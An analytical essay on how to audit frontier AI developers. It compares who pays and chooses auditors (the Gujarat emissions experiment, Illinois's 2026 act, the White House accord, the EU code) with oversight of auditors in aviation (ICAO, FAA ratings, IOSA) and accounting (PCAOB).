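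A country like the United States might need hundreds of public staff to audit AI. Stein and colleagues started with the roughly 1,800 people in comparable jobs at the FAA and scaled that number to the American AI industry's 2024 revenue of about $25 billion, which gave 600 to 900 staff. Their estimate based on medical devices was 100 to 200. They call these first, simplistic estimates, and the AI industry's revenue is a poor guide to how many audits it needs.

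They also say that they did not measure how effective any of the nine regimes was. They assume that a regime works well when its auditors suit its risks, and acknowledge that politics and history also shaped the regimes. So although the study is good evidence of what governments do, it is weak evidence of what they should do. Its recommended split still makes practical sense because fewer people would handle the findings most useful to an attacker.

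### The case for private auditors

Brundage and colleagues would rely more on private organisations, both commercial and non-profit, and give them deep access to companies' secrets. They doubt that governments alone would have enough technical expertise and staff or adapt quickly enough. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can build such expertise, but its American counterpart has no permanent leader. A private auditor could also work in several countries, so each government would not have to hire its own team.

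The two papers are closer than their emphasis suggests, and Robert Trager is an author of both. Brundage and colleagues want a public check on the auditors, and Stein and colleagues want private firms to do much of the auditing. They differ mainly over the most sensitive model tests.

Private auditing depends on keeping auditors honest. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period before people move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

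The waiting period would be hard on such a small field. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI safety law, lists contributors who have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the state agency that receives developers' incident reports. These moves are not improper, but an auditor who may later apply for a job with a developer has a reason to be lenient, whoever pays for the audit.

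Defenders of company-paid auditing reply that auditors have reputations to protect. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after approving the false accounts of the energy company Enron. Andersen's fate must have frightened other auditors, but the case also shows how little concern for reputation can do to prevent a bad audit. Andersen had thousands of clients and could afford to lose Enron, which paid it $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's revenue. That money mattered far more to the partners who handled the account, and more than half of it was for services other than auditing.

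An auditor that specialises in frontier AI has perhaps half a dozen possible clients, so losing one would hurt the whole organisation. It may also have less reason than a financial auditor to fear that a lax audit will be exposed. Enron's bankruptcy revealed that its accounts were false, whereas an AI developer with poor safeguards may go for years without an accident that anyone can trace to those safeguards.

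After Enron, American law required a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, to hire a listed company's auditor. It also barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. AI developers could adopt both rules without waiting for a regulator. But directors answer to shareholders, who might suffer as much as managers would from bad publicity about a model.

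### When Gujarat changed who paid

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must have a private auditor measure their emissions. The factories used to choose and pay these auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 factories, selected at random.

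For the selected plants, the experiment changed several things at once:

- It assigned auditors to plants at random.
- It paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's readings, a procedure known as a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

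Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the independent measurements showed that 59% did. The new arrangement made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit.

The plants' emissions also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator could close a plant for extreme violations.

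The experiment made all its changes at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment, random assignment or the back-checks. A scheme that copied only the central pool and let companies keep choosing their auditors might get a much weaker result.

The same researchers also tested public inspection in Gujarat, in a study published in 2018. They doubled the rate of government inspections at some plants, assigning the extra visits at random, and compliance rose only slightly. The regulator's own inspectors had already been fairly good at choosing the worst plants to visit, so the extra visits found fewer extreme violations. More inspections therefore can't replace good targeting. Targeting may be less of a problem with frontier AI, since a regulator could examine every developer, but it would still have to choose which models and teams to look at.

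### Could it work with six developers?

Random assignment is feasible with few companies. If four qualified auditors drew lots every year for six developers, each developer would have only a one in four chance of getting the same auditor again, and it could not reward a lenient one by renewing the contract. But auditors need time to learn how a developer works, and annual changes would waste much of that knowledge. Non-renewable terms of about three years might be a reasonable compromise.

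The assignment would have to include a right of access, because AI auditors depend on developers for information as well as money. METR has long refused payment from developers for its evaluations, yet it still needs their permission to see unreleased models. A central pool would not remove that dependence. Access was less of a problem for Gujarat's auditors because each plant had to admit the auditor it was randomly assigned.

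Back-checks would work for some parts of an AI audit. A second team could repeat a sample of the tests, or compare the dates when a safety team approved models with the models' release dates. Like a SOC 2 auditor's sample of access approvals, a random sample of findings would probably expose an auditor who often reported falsely, but could easily miss a single false finding. One false statement about a dangerous model may matter more than all the other findings combined, so the second team should check every finding that affects a decision to release a model, and sample only the rest.

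Other parts of an AI audit have no equivalent of a smoke reading. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Two honest teams might disagree about how likely a model is to deceive its users. Paying auditors to agree with a back-check would then encourage them to guess the second team's answer. Accuracy bonuses should be limited to checkable facts, and auditors should be free to explain disagreements about the rest.

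The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. In England, a central body appoints private firms to audit most local councils, so the councils' managers have little say in the choice. By the deadline for the 2022–23 accounts, the firms had completed 1% of the audits. Too few auditors were willing to do the work, and central appointment did not increase their number. An AI scheme that needed one team for each developer and another for back-checks could easily face the same shortage, particularly if conflicts of interest ruled out several candidates. Government institutes could do some of the back-checks at first, since they already have people who can test models.

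Money is a smaller obstacle, because six rich companies could easily finance a shared pool for audits. A public body could set each company's share by a formula, so that none could cut its contribution after a bad report.

### What Illinois will require

Illinois chose to have companies pay for their own audits, with some safeguards. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, became law on 6 July 2026. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each such company must hire an independent auditor every year, from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later.

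The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they manage catastrophic risks. These rules cover risks from models used only inside the company, which many earlier audits left out. But the company writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, so an auditor could truthfully report that the company had kept to a weak framework.

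The access terms are strong. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company must publish. The company can require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and take no notes. This protects secrets, but a ban on notes would make the auditor's reasoning harder to check later.

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. It must keep the full version for as long as it offers a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

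DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report. Lawmakers seem to have expected the state to obtain one sometimes, because the act exempts full reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests. Giving the attorney general a clear right to read full reports would be a small change, and the company would no longer be the only judge of its own redactions.

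The safeguards on independence are much weaker than those in Gujarat. The act lets a company choose its auditor and switch to another the following year, so the company could drop an auditor for being too critical. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the company consulting services. Nor does it limit how many years an auditor may serve.

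If a developer fails to have an audit, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations. For the smallest developer the act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The lead auditor must sign the report, but the act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false one.

The Illinois act already makes large developers share the state's costs of administering it. Lawmakers could move towards Gujarat's system by collecting audit fees in the same way and letting the state assign the auditors.

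California's SB 53 differs in requiring no independent audit. Ziosi describes it as relying on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. That leaves more of the verification to public staff. A separate California law passed this year will require AI auditors to register with the state, but it doesn't specify who hires them.

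### An auditor by New Year's Eve

The federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an executive order and an accord with AI companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them.

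The accord contained four commitments but no dates. Those came in early December, after the government's AI task force met the six companies that had signed: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each has agreed to do:

| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Create an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
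| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Have independent directors meet to check compliance (a goal, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

The commitments are voluntary, and they set no date for the auditors to finish. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards for its controls. The auditor might help improve them, but would then have a stake in saying they work.

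Anthropic and OpenAI already work with outside evaluators, so they may easily meet the December deadline if evaluators count as auditors. METR, which works with both, did not regard its earlier evaluations as audits. A company could also meet the deadline by hiring an accounting firm to look at a few security controls. The public will be able to check the hiring date easily, but will learn little from it unless the companies also publish what the auditor may examine and who sees the result.

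The accord's one advantage over Illinois's law is that it starts a year earlier. The board committees could make the accord more useful by hiring the auditors themselves and receiving their reports directly, as the committees of listed companies do.

### The European code and the bill in Congress

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also leaves the choice of evaluator to the company. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. They can skip this step if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator after a proper search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. If they can't find one, they must account for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. Because there are few evaluators, companies may have to use this second exception often, and having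 it gives them little reason to help the field grow.

The code covers evaluations of models, which are narrower than Illinois's audits of whether a company follows its own rules. But the AI Act behind it gives the European Commission powers that Illinois lacks. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the act set August 2026 as the start of its power to fine developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that chose a weak evaluator would therefore run some risk that the Commission would appoint a better one.

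In the United States, a bipartisan bill called the FRONTIER Act would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported on 15 September that OpenAI supported parts of the bill, including the audits, and that this was the first time the company had backed such a federal requirement. The bill was still before Congress at the time, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the current session ends in early January. Members of both parties have also circulated another draft bill, the Great American AI Act. According to DLA Piper, it would have the federal government license auditors, while developers would continue to hire them.

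OpenAI's support is consistent with its commercial interests. A company that pays for a thorough audit is at a disadvantage if its rivals don't have to, and a federal law would bind them all. It might also spare developers from dealing with each state separately. Illinois, for example, will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own, but only if the federal law requires independent audits at least as strict as those Illinois requires.

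## Who checks the auditors?

Even a well-paid and independent auditor can do poor work, and the company under audit may not want to complain. Accreditation bodies supervise the firms that issue ISO security certificates, and the allegations against Delve show what customers fear when supervision is weak. Aviation has an international body that audits government inspectors, and American accounting has a public board that inspects audit firms. Both bodies get much of their power from people's strong desire to enter a market.

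### How ICAO audits a government

When a foreign airliner lands in Los Angeles, American officials mostly rely on another country's officials to have licensed its pilots and checked its maintenance. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise each other's licences and certificates if these meet minimum international standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) launched its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme in 1999 to check whether governments were enforcing those standards. ICAO audits the national aviation authority, not the airlines.

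ICAO's auditors use a standard list of questions, which had 790 questions in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, the questions cover eight "critical elements". Five concern what a country has set up: aviation law, detailed regulations, a properly funded authority, qualified staff and technical guidance. The other three concern what the authority does: licensing, continuing surveillance and getting safety problems fixed. A country's score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer.

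The country then draws up a plan to correct the failings, and ICAO may send a second team to check the results. Nigeria scored 70.12% in 2023. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that a team returned in April 2026 to collect evidence of the corrections, and LogistAfrica's *Nigeria* gives the new score as 91.45%.

A percentage can hide a serious danger because every question counts equally. ICAO therefore issues a separate warning, called a significant safety concern, when a country creates an immediate risk by letting an airline or other operator continue without meeting minimum requirements. It sends the details to all its member states. ICAO (2025) identified 11 such concerns from 2022 to 2024. Nine remained open at the end of that period, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

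ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members by then, but the evidence that its audits improve safety is mixed. Among 159 countries, the average score rose from 62% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. When ICAO compared successive audits of the same country over that decade, 50 scores had risen and 39 had fallen. In the last three years, 25 rose by an average of 11 points and 17 fell by an average of 17, so there was almost no change overall. ICAO chooses countries partly by risk, so the countries in these comparisons may have been doing worse than most.

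ICAO also compares the number of fatal accidents since 1999 with a projection based on the lowest accident rate of the previous 25 years. The actual number is far lower, but the projection assumes that flying would not have become safer without the audits. ICAO partly credits better technology and other safety work. An older ICAO report, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, found that audit scores correlated with accident rates. But rich countries can afford both better runways and better inspectors, so the correlation doesn't show what the audits achieved.

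The programme is weakest at getting problems fixed. ICAO's *Insight* (2026) reports 2,862 new findings in 2025 and only 985 closed, some of which may have dated from earlier years. Countries postponed seven activities that year, while ICAO completed 20. About 40% of countries have no working procedure for escalating penalties against airlines that leave problems uncorrected. Old results also remain on record indefinitely, although ICAO's new head of monitoring wants to explore a time limit.

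### Losing access to American airspace

ICAO cannot ground an airline, but its member countries can refuse to let one fly in. The FAA began assessing foreign aviation authorities in 1992 and has published the results since 1994. It assesses the authorities of countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to, or have code-sharing agreements, under which one airline sells seats on another's flights. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* lists only two ratings. Category 1 means the country's authority oversees airlines to ICAO's standards, and Category 2 means it doesn't.

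After a downgrade to Category 2, the country's airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add more. The FAA inspects them more closely, and American airlines must suspend code-sharing with them, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. These limits penalize the airlines for their government's failings, which gives them a strong reason to demand better inspectors.

Thailand lost Category 1, the top US aviation safety rating, in 2015 because it had too few technical staff and had problems certifying the transport of hazardous goods. It resolved ICAO's significant safety concern in 2017 but did not regain Category 1 until April 2025, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). For a decade, no Thai airline could start a service to the United States. LatinNews' *In brief* (2026) reports that Mexico was in Category 2 from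 May 2021 to September 2023 and has just been through another assessment.

An FAA official, assessing the agency's own work, told the Flight Safety Foundation that the programme had probably done more for international aviation safety than any other and had raised standards in more than 100 countries. Broderick's *FAA Eyes Changes To Foreign Civil Aviation Authority Audit Program* reports that 78 countries were in Category 1 and five in Category 2 in 2024. Those figures exclude countries with no air links to the United States, which have less to lose from weak oversight.

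The American rating and ICAO's score can also conflict. Argentina scored only 60.47% in ICAO's 2022 audit but was still in Category 1 when the FAA came to reassess it in April 2026, as AirInsight (2026) reported. ICAO made a follow-up visit to Argentina in 2023, so the low score may have been out of date. ICAO audits the United States too, and its 2024 audit of the FAA found no significant safety concerns, according to The Air Current.

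### One audit for many airlines

Airlines also check each other, since an airline that sells seats on a partner's flights wants those flights to be safe. Each used to send its own auditors. Since 2003 the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, has run the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA), whose results airlines can share. Auditors use a manual of 916 standards to assess how an airline manages its operations. The airline owns the report, and other airlines and regulators can ask to see it. IATA estimates that IOSA has prevented more than 6,400 duplicate audits.

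In May 2026 the registry listed 449 airlines, 94 of which were not IATA members, according to IATA (2026). A member that loses its registration also loses its IATA membership. It may lose code-sharing partners too, because the FAA and European authorities use IOSA when they approve such agreements.

IATA often compares the accident rates of airlines on the registry with those of other airlines. The figures below come from IATA (2023) and IATA (2026).

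| Period | IOSA airlines, accidents per million flights | Other airlines |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 to about 2022 | 1.40 | 3.49 |
| 2022 | 0.70 | 2.82 |
| 2025 | 0.98 | 2.55 |

IATA's claim that this record "demonstrates that the implementation of global standards improves safety" is too strong, because safer airlines may be more likely to apply. Airlines on the registry may also fly different aircraft in different places. In 2025, African airlines had 7.86 accidents per million flights and North Asian airlines had 0.16, a much larger gap than the one between IOSA airlines and the rest.

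The type of aircraft matters too. Turboprops had 4.08 accidents per million flights in 2025, and jets 1.03. From IATA's totals, airlines outside IOSA made about 8.2 million flights, and turboprops of all airlines made about 3.7 million. Suppose that the audit had no effect and that airlines outside IOSA flew all the turboprops. Their accident rate would then be

(3.7 × 4.08 + 4.5 × 1.03) / 8.2 ≈ 2.4

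and the rate for IOSA airlines would be 1.03. That is nearly the whole published gap. Some IOSA airlines do fly turboprops, so the real effect of aircraft type must be smaller, but the example shows how little the raw comparison proves. It would be more informative to follow the same airlines before and after they joined.

In IATA's audits, auditors now concentrate on each airline's main risks instead of giving every airline the same checklist. In 2025 they found twice as many failings per audit as in conventional audits, while checking fewer standards. This suggests that the long checklist took up time auditors could have spent better, although more findings don't necessarily mean fewer accidents.

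Buyers of AI could share audits in the same way. A bank, a hospital and a school that use the same model all want to know whether its developer follows its own release procedures, and they could all rely on one good report. Each would still have to test the model for its own purpose.

### The board that inspects accountants

People who want an "auditor of auditors" for AI most often cite the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. Before then, American accountants had supervised themselves, largely through peer review. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's five members, only two of whom may be certified accountants. A levy on listed companies and brokers funds its work.

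An accounting firm must register with the board before it can audit a company listed in the United States. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and most others at least once every three years. Inspectors select particular audits, often ones they consider risky, read the working papers, and question the people who did the work. The board can fine a firm, bar individuals from auditing listed companies, or revoke the firm's registration.

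The board's inspectors still find many audits in which the auditor gathered too little evidence to support the opinion. These made up 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024, when the rate at the four largest firms was 20%. These rates probably overstate the problem, because inspectors look for risky audits and a poorly supported opinion may still be correct. Even so, registration and a signed opinion don't guarantee that an auditor did enough work.

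There is fairly good evidence that inspection helps. Some countries refused to let the board inspect local firms that audited companies listed in America, so the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors who faced inspection with auditors who didn't. In a 2016 study, he found that those who faced inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began.

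China was among the countries that refused. In 2020 Congress voted to remove foreign companies from American stock exchanges if the board could not inspect their auditors for three years in a row, and it later cut this to two. China gave the board full access in 2022. As with Thai airlines, the threat of losing a valuable market worked after years of requests had failed. The first published reports covered eight audits by two firms, and seven had serious deficiencies.

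The board has had its own failures. Former board employees who had moved to the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and KPMG staff went back over the paperwork for some of them. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined the firm $50 million in 2019. An AI inspectorate could have the same problem if its staff left to join the auditors they had inspected.

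AI audits would be easier to inspect than financial audits in one respect, because an inspector could rerun the auditor's tests years later if the developer kept a copy of the model, whereas nobody can recount last year's stock in a warehouse. Judgments about a company's governance can't be rerun this way, so inspectors would need the auditor's notes, but Illinois lets a developer forbid notes on sensitive material.

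### Registering AI auditors

Under California's SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will convene working groups to write standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, which check whether developers follow their safety protocols and the law. AB 1405, also in California, creates a registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or carrying out AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study how the state might license verification organisations, and lawmakers could consider a bill early in 2027. Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified on the California bills, describes the three laws as groundwork, which seems right.

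With a registry, the state can see who is auditing and remove bad auditors, but it first has to find out who they are. The accounting board does this by reading finished audits, and California will need someone to do the same. Accountants who issue SOC 2 reports already belong to a licensed profession, yet it took an anonymous client to warn others about Delve.

California also has to decide how much to demand of auditors. More than 600 small accounting firms stopped auditing listed companies in the years after the accounting board's creation, and researchers found that they had tended to do worse work than those that stayed. Listed companies still had enough auditors to choose from, but AI has so few that a strict entry test might leave developers with almost nobody to hire. Provisional registration, with an early inspection of each new auditor's work, would be a sensible way to start.

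The federal government has not gone even this far. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of auditors' work.

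Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits, and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms. But the criticism is correct, as anyone can confirm by checking the accord. The better question is what qualifications auditors should have. Desai accepts that people who test models and people who audit company controls have different skills, and that neither group is automatically able to judge every part of an AI system. Requiring accounting credentials could shut out organisations such as METR, while requiring only technical skill could admit people who have never audited anything. It would make more sense to register auditors for particular kinds of work, much as a pilot's licence lists the types of aircraft the pilot may fly.

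### A board to keep the standards current

Inspectors also need an agreed standard for a good AI audit. Manheim and colleagues propose an AI audit standards board to supply one. Its standards would cover how to audit AI systems, rather than what a model or its developer must do. The board would involve the public as well as companies and governments.

Manheim and colleagues use ChatGPT to show how quickly a written standard can go out of date. It went from text alone to handling images in less than a year, so an auditor following a standard written at its launch would have missed whole classes of problem. A fixed test also loses its value once developers know the questions. They cite FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark for which OpenAI had undisclosed access to many of the questions and answers. Unlike a law that named particular tests, a standing board could replace tests as they leaked.

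They warn that standards written by industry lack credibility, and that inconsistent national standards for medicines have caused duplication and harmed consumers, especially in poorer countries. Both are good reasons for a public board with an international outlook. But industry can still influence a public board, since most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. The accounting board limits how many of its members may be accountants, and a similar limit on people from AI developers would be worth adopting.

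### Could an international body certify countries?

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues propose an international AI organisation modelled partly on ICAO. It would certify countries instead of companies, by checking whether each government enforced agreed minimum standards on its own developers. Member countries would ban imports of goods containing or made with AI from uncertified countries. They would also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries.

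Certifying countries would keep the organisation small, because national regulators would do the detailed work and it would not have to examine each model. ICAO manages with a roster of 114 auditors and other experts, many of them on loan from member governments. The approach also gets around part of the problem of missing standards. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that there is little agreement about AI's key risks, but most of ICAO's questions are about whether an authority can do its job. Similar questions for AI would be easy to write:

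| ICAO's critical element | A possible question about AI |
|---|---|
| Law | Can officials demand a developer's records and test its models? |
| Regulations | Do the rules cover models that developers use only internally? |
| Organisation | Does an agency have clear responsibility and enough money? |
| Qualified staff | Can it recruit and keep people who understand frontier models? |
| Guidance | Do its inspectors have current methods and tools? |
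| Licensing | Does it check auditors before they start work? |
| Surveillance | Does it inspect developers and auditors regularly? |
| Fixing problems | Does it follow up bad findings until someone corrects them? |

A government could answer all eight questions well and still permit a dangerous model, just as a country can score highly in an ICAO audit and still have a crash. The answers would be useful anyway, and few governments would answer well today.

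Aviation's sanctions are harder to transfer to AI. A country that bars unsafe airliners from landing protects its own people from most of the danger. An import ban on AI models would not give the same protection, because a country that refused to buy a foreign model could still suffer a cyberattack carried out with it. The ban would also be hard to enforce, since customs officers cannot tell whether the designer of a car part used an uncertified model.

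Chips are a closer equivalent to airspace. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, so a small group of countries could withhold them from a government that failed its audit. Withholding them would slow the training of new models but wouldn't affect weights that people had already downloaded. The United States already restricts chip sales to China for national security reasons, so China would need a credible promise that passing the audit would restore its access to the chips.

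Power is also more concentrated in AI than in aviation. Most countries need access to other countries' airports, and the United States can shut out Thai airlines while losing little. Frontier AI developers are mostly American or Chinese. If the United States failed the organisation's audit, other governments would have to give up models their companies rely on to act on the finding. Even in aviation, a bad finding has limited effect on a large country with willing partners. Russia had an unresolved safety concern at the end of 2024, and its airlines still flew to many countries.

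The American ratings began seven years before ICAO's compulsory audits, and ICAO ran a voluntary programme in between. AI auditing could develop in the same order, starting with a large market that sets conditions for entry. The European Union is best placed to go first, because its AI Act already applies to foreign developers who sell there. It could accept audits from countries that supervise their auditors properly, and require a second audit, in Europe, of developers from other countries.
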